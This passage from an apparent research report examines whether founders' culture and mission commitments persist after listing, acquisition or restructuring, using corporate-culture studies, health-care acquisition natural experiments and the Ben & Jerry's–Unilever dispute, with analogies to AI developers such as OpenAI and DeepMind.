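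These percentages show that something about each company is stable, but not that its founders' values are the reason. A fixed effect also captures a company's line of business and how it runs its calls. In the same method, company effects account for 89% of the explained variation in one measure of corporate debt, and a steady level of debt may have little to do with anyone's values.

### How far culture goes back to the founders

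Li and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing the culture of 1,236 companies that listed in 2002 or later at the time of listing and afterwards. With industry, year and company characteristics held constant, companies that scored one point higher at listing scored on average 0.47 of a point higher in later years.

The influence of early culture faded faster once founders had left. In the simplest version of the model, one extra point at listing is worth the following number of points *t* years later:

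all companies: 0.781 − 0.078 × ln(*t*)

years with no founder as chief executive or director: 0.821 − 0.113 × ln(*t*)

Li and colleagues report that the effect takes about 150 years to halve under the first formula. The second formula implies about 38 years. Neither figure deserves much weight, because the data cover only two decades. The formulas give 0.60 and 0.56 at ten years, so a founder's departure makes little difference over the period that matters for today's AI developers.

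The data also start only when a company lists, and half the companies with known founding dates were at least nine years old by then. The researchers found that early culture still predicted later culture among companies that listed within ten years of their founding, but they could not observe the founding itself.

Li and colleagues found a weaker result when they scored employees' reviews on Glassdoor, a website where staff rate their employers anonymously. With the same controls, one extra point at listing predicted only 0.11 of an extra point later, or 0.34 when the researchers averaged the first three years. Random variation in a single year's reviews may explain part of the difference from the earnings calls. The rest could mean that executives' language is more stable than the workplace their staff describe, which would matter to anyone who judges a safety commitment by what a company's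 leaders say.

The researchers next tested whether founders' backgrounds predict a company's early culture. They used founders' surnames and old census records to infer which country their ancestors came from, then looked up how uncomfortable people there tend to be with uncertainty. Companies had higher culture scores when their founders' ancestors came from countries where people are more uncomfortable with uncertainty. The researchers assumed that founders started work at 24, and companies whose founders turned 24 in a recession had lower scores. Growing up near the historical American frontier made no detectable difference.

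Li and colleagues also report higher scores where founders grew up in racially diverse counties. However, they report an average diversity of 0.859, and their formula, which uses five racial groups, cannot give a value above 0.8. Until someone explains this discrepancy, even the direction of the result is uncertain.

The researchers argue that the effects of founders' backgrounds are probably causal, because companies do not choose their founders the way they choose chief executives. But the effects are small. Across 802 companies, founders' backgrounds, company characteristics, industry and founding period together explained no more than 18% of the variation in early culture. Many of these companies were already decades old at the time of their first available culture score, so later events could have obscured the founders' influence.

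### When culture does change

Large, lasting changes in culture were rare. Li and colleagues divided companies into 20 bands by culture score and looked for moves of at least five bands lasting at least three years. Among companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American listed companies, they found 59 such moves up and 57 down in two decades. These tended to accompany wider changes in the company's organisation or business conditions.

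Replacing the chief executive seldom changed a firm's culture for long. When a board replaced one for poor performance, culture shifted for about two years and then returned to its earlier level. Habits that a new leader wants to remove can also last. Uber appointed Dara Khosrowshahi after its founder stepped down, and a year later he acknowledged that its aggressive culture was changing far more slowly than he had hoped.

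Li and colleagues suggest that culture lasts partly because companies keep people who fit it. They studied 1.8 million immigrant employees at 3,538 companies and estimated each person's values from surveys in his or her country of origin. Employees whose estimated values were closer to their employer's were less likely to leave. This supports that explanation, although a national average is a crude guide to what one employee believes. Li and colleagues also expect culture to persist less during major technological disruption, because inherited habits are then less useful. If they are right, AI developers' early cultures would probably last less time than those of the average company in the sample.

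### Founders' models of employment

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies studied much younger firms. Its researchers visited 173 technology companies in Silicon Valley, mostly in 1994 and 1995. The typical company was six years old. OpenAI was about ten when it recapitalised and DeepMind was about four when Google bought it, so both were closer in age to these companies than to the long-established ones in *Set in Stone*.

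For *Labor Pains* (2001), Baron, Hannan and Burton asked a founder of each company what organisational model they had in mind at the start, and asked the current chief executive about the present one. They classified the answers by what tied staff to the company, how it chose them and how it controlled their work. About two-thirds of the founders' answers fitted one of five models or differed from one in a single respect.

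| Founder's model | What ties staff to the company | How it chooses staff | How it controls work | Companies that began with it | Share still in the same category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Colleagues and culture | 50 | 52% |
| Commitment | A sense of belonging | Fit with the culture | Colleagues and culture | 21 | 71% |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 15 | 53% |
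| Autocracy | Pay | Skills for the task | Direct oversight | 10 | 40% |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Formal procedures | 9 | 67% |
| None of the five | Varies | Varies | Varies | 48 | 54% |

Many companies changed their model within a few years. Of the 93 with usable figures on staff turnover, only 44% kept the same model on all three dimensions. The figure was 57% where a founder was still chief executive and 23% where no founder was. *Set in Stone* could not have detected changes this early, because most of its companies were older when their scores began. Founding features may be least secure in the first decade, which is when AI developers have been sold or restructured.

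Staff turnover was higher at companies that had changed their model. In its simplest form, the relationship that Baron and colleagues estimated is:

√(annual turnover in %) = 2.594 + 0.660 × (number of dimensions changed)

The estimates in *Labor Pains* imply annual turnover of about 7% at a company that kept its model and 21% at one that changed all three dimensions of it. The paper reports the difference as 3.9 percentage points because it squares only the increase. Squaring each total before subtracting gives 14 points. The link between changing the model and higher turnover remained after the researchers controlled for company size and age, changes of chief executive, venture funding and stock-market listing. The extra departures were concentrated among the longest-serving staff, whom the researchers describe as a disenchanted "old guard".

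Baron and colleagues could not date the changes, so some companies may have changed their model because people were already leaving. The study also relied on the memories of founders, who might have described the original plan to match what the company became. But an earlier analysis from the project found that the model founders remembered predicted how much management and administration a company later had, while the current chief executive's model did not. If founders had adjusted their answers to fit the present, the chief executive's model should have been the better predictor.

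A later paper from the project, *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), argues that changing the founders' employment model destabilises a young company more than replacing a founder as chief executive, because staff see the model as part of what the company is. Stanford's business school reports in a summary of the research (Stanford GSB, 2007) that a new leader alone did not significantly raise a company's risk of failure. By analogy, a buyer that leaves a laboratory's working methods alone might disturb it less than an existing owner who rewrites them. However, the project did not test acquisitions, and how a company employs people differs from what it promises the public.

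### Integrity before and after listing

Luigi Zingales, one of the economists behind the model of amoral drift, has also studied whether listed companies find it harder to keep their integrity. In *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015), he, Luigi Guiso and Paola Sapienza compared the values companies advertise with what their employees think of management. They counted a company as advertising integrity if its website used at least one word from a list that, according to Li and colleagues, included "ethics", "honesty" and "transparency".

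Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales found no link between the values companies advertise and their performance. Companies performed better where employees saw top managers as trustworthy and ethical, but listed companies were less able than private ones to sustain this kind of integrity. Common measures of corporate governance made little difference. These findings are consistent with amoral drift and suggest that a statement of values on a website is poor evidence of how managers behave.

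However, companies that list differ from those that stay private. They may be larger, grow faster or need more outside money, and any of these could affect how staff see their managers. A simple comparison of the two groups cannot show whether listing lowers integrity or whether companies with lower integrity are more likely to list.

Li and colleagues avoid part of this problem by following the same companies over time. They used Glassdoor reviews for 374 companies, from up to five years before listing to five years after, and found no significant change in culture. This does not refute the earlier finding, because their score adds five values together, so a rise in innovation could offset a fall in integrity. Integrity was also the least stable of the five values in the earnings calls. The full model explained 53% of its variation, compared with between 65% and 75% for the others. Tracking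 integrity alone through many listings would be a better test.

### Who stays after an acquisition

*Set in Stone* provides less evidence about acquisitions. It reports no significant change in culture after large deals, while Li and colleagues' slides from May 2026, which cover 799 deals, report "some impact". Both results mainly concern buyers, because a company bought outright stops holding its own earnings calls and drops out of the data. The researchers checked whether companies that leave the stock market distort their results, but excluded those that left because of a merger or acquisition.

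Employment records can track a company's staff after it is sold. J. Daniel Kim's *Organizational Mismatch* (2020) used United States Census data on about 3,700 young high-technology companies acquired between 1990 and 2011. It compared 230,000 of their employees with people the same buyers had hired in the ordinary way in the same year, matched on pay, age and sex. In the first year after the acquisition, 34% of the acquired employees left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires. Across the study's estimates, the gap ranged from 8 to 22 percentage points, and it became much smaller over time.

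Kim's explanation is that ordinary hires choose their new employer, while most acquired staff have no say. To test this, he rated each company as more entrepreneurial if people who left it before the deal had tended to join start-ups. Acquired staff were more likely to leave when their old company was more entrepreneurial than the buyer, but a similar mismatch made no clear difference to ordinary hires. High earners among the acquired staff were also more likely to leave, so buyers lost some of the people they had most wanted.

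The 34% figure excludes two groups that matter for a founding commitment. The first is founders and people who joined in a company's first quarter, though Kim reports consistent results with them included. The second is the roughly 10% of acquired staff who never properly joined the buyer. Counting this second group as departures raises the loss to about 41%. The records do not distinguish resignations from dismissals, so they cannot be used to count how many people left on principle.

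Kim compared acquired staff with the buyer's other new recruits, so the results don't show how many of the acquired staff would have left without a sale. Some might have, because a start-up that attracts a buyer may already be losing people or running out of money. Estimating that number would require a comparison with staff at similar start-ups that nobody bought.

The terms of a deal seem to affect who stays. The published version of the study, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024), found a smaller gap where the founders stayed together, where staff had longer service, and where the buyer kept the start-up separate instead of absorbing it. But buyers choose these arrangements, and may keep a start-up separate because it is already working well.

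### An illustration of growth and dilution

Rapid hiring would reduce the founding staff's share of the workforce even if everyone stayed. The example below uses invented figures to compare this effect with that of a sale. A company starts with 100 people, and 15% of the founding staff leave each year, slightly more than the 13% average turnover in the Stanford sample. In the year after a sale, departures rise from 15% to a third of the remaining founding staff, which is close to Kim's first-year figure.

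| After five years | Founding staff remaining | Share of workforce if headcount grows 50% a year | Share of workforce without growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | 44 | 6% | 44% |
| One sale | 35 | 5% | 35% |

With growth of 50% a year, the company has about 760 employees after five years. That growth alone cuts the founding staff's share from 44% to 6%, while a sale without growth cuts it to 35%. Headcount growth of 5% a year would reduce that share about as much over five years as the sale does.

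Founding staff's share of the workforce is an incomplete measure, because the sale removes about ten people and growth removes none. If those ten run the safety tests, losing them could matter more than hiring hundreds of others. Founding staff who remain in a growing company may also hold senior posts and train the newcomers. The companies in *Set in Stone* were typically several decades old by 2021, and their cultures remained distinct even though few of their first employees could still have worked there.

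An AI laboratory that stayed independent and grew quickly could have a smaller share of founding staff than one that was sold and grew slowly. To isolate the effect of a sale, researchers therefore have to compare laboratories that were growing at similar rates.

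## Natural experiments: what buyers change in the organisations they buy

Health care provides the best evidence of what a new owner changes. Clinics, hospitals and nursing homes are sold often, and insurance records show how each one treated its patients, and how many died, before and after a sale. Researchers can use these sales as natural experiments, in which a change happens to affect some organisations but not similar ones. The records measure conduct and harm, whereas culture scores based on earnings calls mostly measure what executives say.

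### Difference-in-differences

Comparing changes rather than levels is called difference-in-differences, and most of the health care studies use it. Suppose that 16 of every 100 patients at a group of clinics go into hospital in an average month. A chain buys the clinics, and two years later the figure is 15. At similar clinics that nobody bought, it falls from 15 to 13 over the same period. The estimated effect of the sale is

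(15 − 16) − (13 − 15) = −1 − (−2) = +1

Admissions fell at both the sold clinics and the others, but they fell less at the sold clinics, so the sale caused one extra admission per 100 patients a month. The sold clinics had more admissions before the sale, but this does not affect the estimate because it compares changes in admissions.

Researchers can check whether the sold and unsold clinics followed the same trend before the sale, but they can't observe whether the two groups would have continued to do so without it. They also need to check whether the sold clinics began to treat healthier or sicker people, which would change admissions even if care stayed the same.

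### Dialysis clinics

Dialysis cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, usually in three sessions a week at a clinic. In *How Acquisitions Affect Firm Behavior and Performance*, Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues (2020) used records on nearly a million American patients to study what happened when large chains bought independent clinics. They counted 1,236 purchases between 1998 and 2010 and compared the acquired clinics mainly with independent clinics that no chain bought.

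Medicare, the federal insurance programme that covers most dialysis patients, paid about $128 per session, plus a separate amount for each unit of injected drugs. The most lucrative drug was Epogen (EPO), which treats anaemia but in excess raises the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Comparing similar patients at the same clinic, Eliason and colleagues estimate that EPO doses rose by 129% after the clinic was bought. The unadjusted average dose rose much less, from about 4,700 units a session to 6,200. Much of the gap probably arises because the estimate uses logarithms, which give a lot of weight to patients who go from no EPO to an ordinary dose.

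A switch between two iron drugs is more revealing because it had no obvious medical purpose. Venofer and Ferrlecit do the same job, and Medicare paid almost the same per milligram for each. But Venofer came only in 100 mg vials and Ferrlecit in 62.5 mg vials, and Medicare paid for the whole vial even if staff threw most of it away. A clinic that took 25 mg from each of four vials could bill for 400 mg of Venofer but only 250 mg of Ferrlecit. After clinics were bought, their average use of Venofer doubled and their use of Ferrlecit fell by about a third.

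Staffing and patients' health changed too:

| Measure | Estimated effect of a purchase |
|---|---|
| Patients per employee | +11.7% |
| Patients per dialysis machine | +4.5% |
| Nurses per technician | −15.1% |
| Chance of a hospital admission in a given month | +4.2% |
| Chance of an admission for blood infection | +10.0% |
| Chance of an admission for a heart problem | +2.1% (could be chance) |
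| New patients who join a transplant list or get a kidney within a year | −8.5% |
| New patients who survive one year | −1.7% |
| New patients who survive two years | −2.9% |
| Patients whose blood is cleaned adequately | +2.1% |
| Medicare's payment per session | +6.9% |

The fall in one-year survival means that about 13 more of every 1,000 new patients died within a year. The transplant result is harder to interpret, because the records do not show whether clinics referred fewer patients or transplant centres turned more away. Clinics employed about as many nurses as before, but they treated about 14% more patients and employed about 5% more technicians, who have less training than nurses.

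The clinics came to resemble their buyers. Within about six months of being bought, their EPO doses had levelled off close to those at clinics the chains had owned all along. Doses also became nearly twice as predictable from patients' characteristics, as one would expect if staff were following a manual. The large chains do have manuals that dictate procedures during treatment. Doses had shown no sign of rising before the sales, so the chains were probably not choosing clinics that were about to change anyway.

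Eliason and colleagues also tested whether care worsened because chains gained local market power, leaving patients with nowhere else to go. The effects were much the same in places with only one clinic, where a purchase cannot reduce competition. Patients also seldom switched clinics. In 98.4% of months, the patient was still at the same clinic a month later, and a purchase made no detectable difference to this. Losing nonprofit status did not explain much either, because most of the effects were similar at clinics that already operated for profit, though drug doses rose somewhat more at the former nonprofits.

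Economies of scale mattered more. Chains bought EPO in bulk at a discount, and the drug accounted for half of the rise in profit per session. An independent clinic that copied the chains' doses would have made only 55% as much profit from them. The previous owners may therefore have given lower doses partly because they paid more for the drug. A buyer with lower costs could find higher doses worthwhile without caring any less about patients.

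These results count against the imprinting prediction that practised routines survive an acquisition. Dosing was part of every working day at these clinics, yet it changed within months. However, the study does not report how many of the original staff stayed, so departures may have made the change easier.

*Association of Hospitalization and Mortality Among Patients Initiating Dialysis* (Erickson, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern among people who started dialysis between 2001 and 2015. Deaths and days in hospital fell in most groups of clinics, but more slowly at independent clinics after chains bought them.

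### Hospitals that converted or changed hands

OpenAI's abandoned plan of December 2024 resembles a hospital's conversion from nonprofit to for-profit status more than it resembles a chain's purchase of a clinic. Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 hospitals that converted with 631 that did not. *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn't mean lower quality, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that they compared the two years before conversion with the two years after, leaving out the year of conversion. Profit margins improved by 2.2% at the converting hospitals and 0.4% at the others. Scores for following recommended treatment rose by about the same amount in both groups (6% and 5.6%), and conversion made no difference to mortality.

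When hospitals converted to for-profit status, their share of poor and minority patients did not fall. In the Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014), Jha calls the question of whether a hospital is for-profit or nonprofit "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve care.

Research on for-profit hospital conversions in the 1990s had generally found that mortality rose along with profit margins. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* points to the public reporting of hospital quality, which began between the two periods. With that reporting in place, a hospital that cut corners on care in the 2000s had more reason to expect patients and insurers to notice.

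Mortality among elderly patients rose after government hospitals passed to private operators, according to *The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), which studied 258 such hospitals between 2000 and 2018. The new operators employed fewer people, raised prices and favoured more profitable patients and services. The paper estimates that the privatisations caused about 920 extra deaths a year by the end of the period, or between three and four per hospital, and saved local governments $694 million a year. According to Stanford University, the number of employed doctors fell by 30% on average, while nursing staff were unaffected.

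The two findings are compatible. Joynt, Orav and Jha studied only the first two years after a conversion, and a few extra deaths a year are hard to detect at a hospital where many patients are very ill. Government hospitals may also have had more room to change, because they were treating more people at a loss. Benjamin Goodair at Oxford led a review of 13 before-and-after studies from high-income countries, and its findings match those of Duggan and colleagues. Goodair told Medical Xpress (2024) that privatising hospitals may reduce costs, but at the expense of quality.

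The effect of a sale also depends on how good the buyer is. *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (2020) examined American hospitals acquired by other hospitals or hospital systems between 2009 and 2013. It found no significant change in mortality or readmissions, but patients rated their experience lower. By the third year, the decline was equivalent to moving from the 50th to the 41st percentile, according to a summary by NIHCM, a health care research foundation. Most of the decline occurred at hospitals whose buyers already had poor ratings. Hospitals with highly rated buyers did not improve, so the harm from a bad buyer may be greater than the benefit from a good one.

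### Private equity

Private equity firms buy companies with investors' money and large loans, usually planning to sell them at a profit within a few years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) studied private equity purchases of American nursing homes. The data cover about 12,400 homes from 2000 to 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of them in 128 deals. All the homes were already for-profit, so a change of legal form cannot explain the results.

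In a simple comparison, deaths during or soon after a short stay increased by about 2%. However, the homes took healthier patients after a purchase, which hid some of the harm. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this by using distance. People tend to go to the nearest nursing home, and how close they lived to a private-equity-owned home was unrelated to their measured health risk. They estimated that going to such a home raised the chance of death by 11%. This estimate applies most directly to patients who chose a home because it was close. A further analysis found a similar average effect for all the Medicare patients in the sample, although a few types of patient did slightly better under private equity.

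Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient after a purchase. The homes employed more registered nurses, who provide the most medical care, and the quality of care for the sickest patients does not seem to have fallen. The extra deaths were mainly among lower-risk patients. A buyer can evidently protect the most visible part of a service while cutting the part that most people rely on.

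Earlier research on nursing homes had found little harm. Gupta and colleagues cite a study of five Ohio chains that found little evidence of a decline in quality, although it did not look at deaths. They also cite two studies in which homes owned by private equity did at least as well as others during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Studies of hospital purchases have found a mixture of harm and no effect. Sneha Kannan, Joseph Bruch and Zirui Song reported in 2023 that preventable adverse events, such as infections, rose by 25% on inpatient wards after a private equity purchase (Harvard Medical School). A 2025 study by Kannan and others compared 49 purchased hospitals with 293 similar ones (HealthDay, 2025). Spending on salaries in emergency departments and intensive care fell by 16% to 18% (Medical Economics), and emergency deaths rose from 52 to 59 per 10,000 visits (DOTmed).

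In intensive care, staffing fell but mortality did not change significantly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds*. The purchased hospitals also transferred more patients, particularly sicker ones, to other hospitals. Some of the harm could therefore have occurred there, or the transfers may have got patients better care.

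A sale can also change whom a hospital treats. *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* (Jiao, 2025) studied 66 purchased hospitals and found that their share of births covered by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, fell by 12%.

The clearest recent null result comes from primary care. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, published in May 2026, found no significant change in hospital admissions and 1.4% fewer emergency visits after private equity firms bought practices. The margin of error for all admissions runs from a 3% fall to a rise of about 0.5%, so an increase as large as the one in dialysis is unlikely. For admissions that good primary care might have prevented, it runs from a 4% fall to a 5% rise, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

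Less is known about specialists. In *Association of Private Equity Acquisition of Physician Practices*, Singh, Song and colleagues (2022) found that spending and patient numbers rose at 578 purchased skin, eye and digestive-disease practices, but so did the share of visits longer than 30 minutes. According to ACEP, the American emergency doctors' association, the federal government's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found too little research to judge how such purchases affect quality.

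### Why the results differ

Buyers tend to do more of whatever earns them money, so the effect on patients depends heavily on how the insurer pays. Dialysis chains raised EPO doses while Medicare paid for the drug by the unit. In 2011, Medicare began to replace this with a single payment covering the session and the drugs. *Comparative changes in treatment practices and clinical outcomes* compared clinics that switched fully to the new system at once with clinics that moved only a quarter of the way. The first group gave patients an average of 42,156 units of EPO a month, and the second gave 54,610. Clinics chose how fast to switch, so other differences between them may have contributed.

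The same explanation fits nursing homes, because quality fell mainly at those that got an above-average share of their income from Medicare. It may also explain the null result in primary care. A practice earns nothing from its patients' hospital stays, so a new owner has no reason to encourage them.

Information about quality helps only if somebody acts on it. Nursing homes' government star ratings fell after private equity purchases, but research that Gupta and colleagues cite finds that patients hardly respond to the ratings. Where customers do respond, competition gives owners a reason to care about quality. In another study they cite, private equity owners made nurses more available in competitive markets and less available in concentrated ones. Competition made no difference in dialysis, probably because patients almost never switch clinics.

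The effect of regulation is the hardest to measure. Most rules apply to sold and unsold organisations alike, so difference-in-differences cancels out much of their effect. Chains and independent clinics faced the same certification standards and still treated patients differently, which suggests that those standards left owners considerable discretion over treatment. From 2012, Medicare could withhold up to 2% of a dialysis provider's payments if too many patients missed targets such as the recommended haemoglobin level. Such a penalty makes bad care more expensive, but only when it causes harms that the regulator measures.

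Studies that compare hospitals under different owners at a single point in time do not show what a change of owner would do, because for-profit and nonprofit hospitals also differ in size, location and patients. Their results are also mixed. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* found that 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals called their staffing unsafe, compared with 54% at nonprofits. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* found slightly lower mortality among heart attack patients at for-profit hospitals (6.26%, compared with 6.53%).

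### How far this carries over to AI developers

The economics of EPO may be the most useful parallel for AI. A chain made more money from each dose than an independent clinic could, so a clinic had more financial reason to give the drug once a chain owned it. A large technology company can make more from a new model than a small laboratory can, because it can put the model into products that people already use. Each month of delay for safety testing therefore costs more after the sale. This could change the laboratory's conduct even if its new owners share its founders' beliefs.

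Large buyers also have their own procedures for approving products, as the dialysis chains had their manuals. If AI follows the same pattern, an absorbed laboratory's testing should start to resemble its owner's within months. An owner that keeps the laboratory separate has less opportunity to impose its procedures. Acquisitions could also spread better procedures, but the study of hospital mergers found no sign of this.

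AI customers can judge whether a model is useful, but they can't easily judge how thoroughly its developer tested it for rare dangers. Dialysis patients are in a similar position, but AI customers can change supplier much more easily, so a developer has good reason to fix faults they notice. This incentive gives much less protection to people who aren't customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried out with a model's help. The developer has no sales to lose from those people, so harming them costs it money only if it leads to court action, regulatory penalties or bad publicity.

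AI staff have much more bargaining power than dialysis staff. Dialysis technicians typically need only 12 months of training, so a chain could expand its workforce cheaply. AI researchers can defend a safety commitment by threatening to leave, which few dialysis nurses could do. That threat protects the commitment only if the researchers who are hard to replace also care about it, and a buyer may find its safety testers easier to replace than the people who train its models.

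The statistical method was applied to 14 million monthly patient records in dialysis, and it transfers badly to a handful of AI developers. If a newly sold laboratory speeds up and a rival does the same in response, the rival is no longer a clean comparison. AI also has no agreed measure of harm. Deaths and hospital admissions are common enough in dialysis for researchers to detect a rise of a few per cent, but the worst accidents that AI developers worry about have not happened.

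Suppose each laboratory has a 1% chance of a serious accident every year, and a sale doubles it to 2%. Over ten years, ten unsold laboratories would have one accident between them on average, and ten sold laboratories would have two. Chance alone would often produce a gap that large, or reverse it, so even a doubled risk could go unnoticed for decades. Researchers who study AI therefore have to look at precautions, which are only indirect evidence of how much danger remains.

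The health studies suggest that a new owner with different procedures and incentives matters more than a new legal form. Hospitals that changed legal form showed no measurable decline in care, and most effects of acquisition on dialysis clinics were similar whether or not the clinic had been a nonprofit. On this evidence, Google's purchase of DeepMind should have changed the laboratory's conduct more than OpenAI's recapitalisation changed OpenAI's. The inference is weaker for OpenAI, because a converted hospital does much the same work as before, whereas OpenAI restructured to raise money on a scale that a charity could not.

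A buyer can also give a safety team more work without cutting its staff, as the chains did with their nurses. A laboratory could keep every safety tester after a sale but release twice as many models, which would halve the testers' time for each one.

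## Case histories of mission-driven companies bought by larger ones

The health care studies measured what buyers do on average, not whether a seller can restrain a buyer by contract. The best evidence on that question is the history of individual companies. Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream maker, sold itself to the consumer goods company Unilever in 2000 under an unusually detailed agreement. The messaging service WhatsApp sold itself to Facebook in 2014 with much weaker protection. The optics maker Zeiss has belonged since the nineteenth century to a foundation that cannot sell it.

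Four questions help compare these cases: whether the promise was precise, who could enforce it, what the owner gave up by keeping it, and how long it lasted.

### What Ben & Jerry's negotiated

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to campaign on issues such as military spending and gay rights. Unilever bought the company, which had annual sales of $237 million, for $43.60 a share, or $326 million in all, according to Just Food. *The Truth About Ben & Jerry's* (2012) calls it a "popular legend" that corporate law forced the directors to accept the offer. The founders said at the time that they would have preferred to stay independent but hoped the company would expand its role in society under Unilever (Food Online, 2000).

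Cohen later filed the merger agreement in court with his *Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (2022). The agreement divides authority between the Ben & Jerry's board and Conopco, Unilever's American subsidiary.

| Matter | Who decides under the 2000 agreement |
|---|---|
| Social mission | The board has "primary responsibility" and works with the chief executive |
| Brand | The board can block the chief executive's decisions on new products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark if a majority reasonably finds that they damage the brand's integrity |
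| Chief executive's appointment, pay and removal | Unilever, after consulting a committee of the board in good faith |
| Annual business plan | Unilever, if it and the board cannot agree |
| Charitable donations | A formula sets the amount and the board allocates it |
| Finance, operations and everything else | Unilever |

The agreement fixed the board at 11 members: seven independent directors, the chief executive, two people chosen by a company called Meadowbrook Lane, and one chosen by Conopco. The independent directors nominated their own successors each year, and Conopco had to elect them. Conopco could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing. Unilever's lawyer Ronald Soiefer said that "perpetuity is what really distinguishes this deal", according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants'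 Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief from the foundation and the company's independent directors in their later lawsuit.

Some of the promises are very precise. The company had to give away, each year,

$1.1 million × (producer prices ÷ 1999 producer prices) × (gallons sold ÷ gallons sold in 1999)

and the sales ratio could never count as less than one. If prices had risen by half and sales had doubled, the donation would be $3.3 million. The social mission is much vaguer. The board's task is "preserving and enhancing the objectives of the historical social mission", as those objectives evolve. The agreement lets the board block marketing it dislikes, but no clause expressly lets it publish a statement that the owner dislikes.

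The enforcement rights in Unilever's agreement to buy Ben & Jerry's are narrower than people thought in 2000. Food Online reported that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. The signed text gives that right to two named people, Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, and only for certain clauses on staff and a small venture fund. The clause against large job cuts lasted two years, and Ben & Jerry's had to stay in Vermont for only five. Any sitting director can go to court over the appointment or removal of directors. The agreement gives only the companies that signed it the right to enforce the clauses on the social mission and the brand, and Unilever owned all of those companies after the merger.

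### Two decades without a public quarrel

The arrangement worked for a long time. In its brief, the Foundation credits the independent directors with preventing the closure of a Vermont factory, resisting cheaper ingredients and adopting standards that excluded genetically modified ones. The Foundation received more than $68 million over 24 years, or about $2.8 million a year. Unlike the dialysis clinics, which soon came to resemble their buyers, Ben & Jerry's kept its own board and operated separately from Unilever's other American ice cream business.

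Unilever also benefited from the mission. Ben & Jerry's became a €1 billion brand, and Unilever became the best-known example of a company that profits by doing good, according to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2024). These two decades are therefore weak evidence that Unilever would keep its promises if doing so lost it money.

### The dispute over sales in occupied territory

In 2021, Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Several American states sold their Unilever investments in protest, so the brand's mission had a cost for its parent company. According to the Foundation's brief, Unilever at first supported the decision but later sold the brand's rights in the territory without the board's consent.

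The independent directors sued in July 2022. *Complaint in Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc. v. Conopco Inc* (2022) relied on the board's primary responsibility for the brand. The board has a veto over four subjects, including use of the trademark, but the clause refers to actions by the chief executive and does not mention a sale by the parent company.

The two sides settled in December 2022 without a ruling on that point. Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority, to give $5 million to organisations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and to pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to Canaan Fair Trade, which supports Palestinian farmers.

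In November 2024, less than two years after the earlier dispute ended, the directors of Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again, alleging that it had blocked a call for a ceasefire in Gaza and three later statements on the war. They later alleged that Unilever had also stopped a post on subjects including the minimum wage and abortion, planned for Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, because the post mentioned him by name. Unilever denies censoring Ben & Jerry's.

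The Foundation's brief alleges that Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice cream business, told Ben & Jerry's chief executive, Dave Stever, in February 2024 to "fix your board" or lose his job. It also alleges that in March 2025 Unilever announced that it would replace Stever within days and gave the directors four days to respond. Unilever says that Stever resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). The agreement left the choice of chief executive to Unilever, so the directors could complain only that it had not consulted them properly. By controlling that appointment, Unilever could influence everything the chief executive and the board were supposed to do together.

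Greenfield resigned in September 2025, after 47 years. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that the company had lost the independence to speak out that the agreement was meant to protect "in perpetuity".

### The move to Magnum

Unilever announced in March 2024 that it would separate its ice cream division. Van den Hoek (2025) writes in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* that the decision drew attention to the future of Ben & Jerry's. The division became The Magnum Ice Cream Company on 6 December 2025, with ter Kulve as chief executive, and Unilever kept a 19.9% stake. According to the Foundation's brief, Magnum had told investors that the split would not change the special governance of Ben & Jerry's.

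Within ten days Magnum had adopted new rules on who could serve as an independent director. The rules limited directors to nine years, including years already served, and required them to sign a new code of conduct. Mittal, who had joined the board in 2008, lost her seat at once, and two other directors had to leave by the end of the year. The agreement sets no limit on total service, and the directors had not asked for anyone's removal. Magnum says that it removed nobody and that the directors had become ineligible. BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) describes the defence as a lawful application of governance rules.

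Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum also accuses Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" behaviour. She has sued Unilever for defamation. Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026) reports her claim that Unilever threatened to publicise allegations of financial misconduct unless she resigned.

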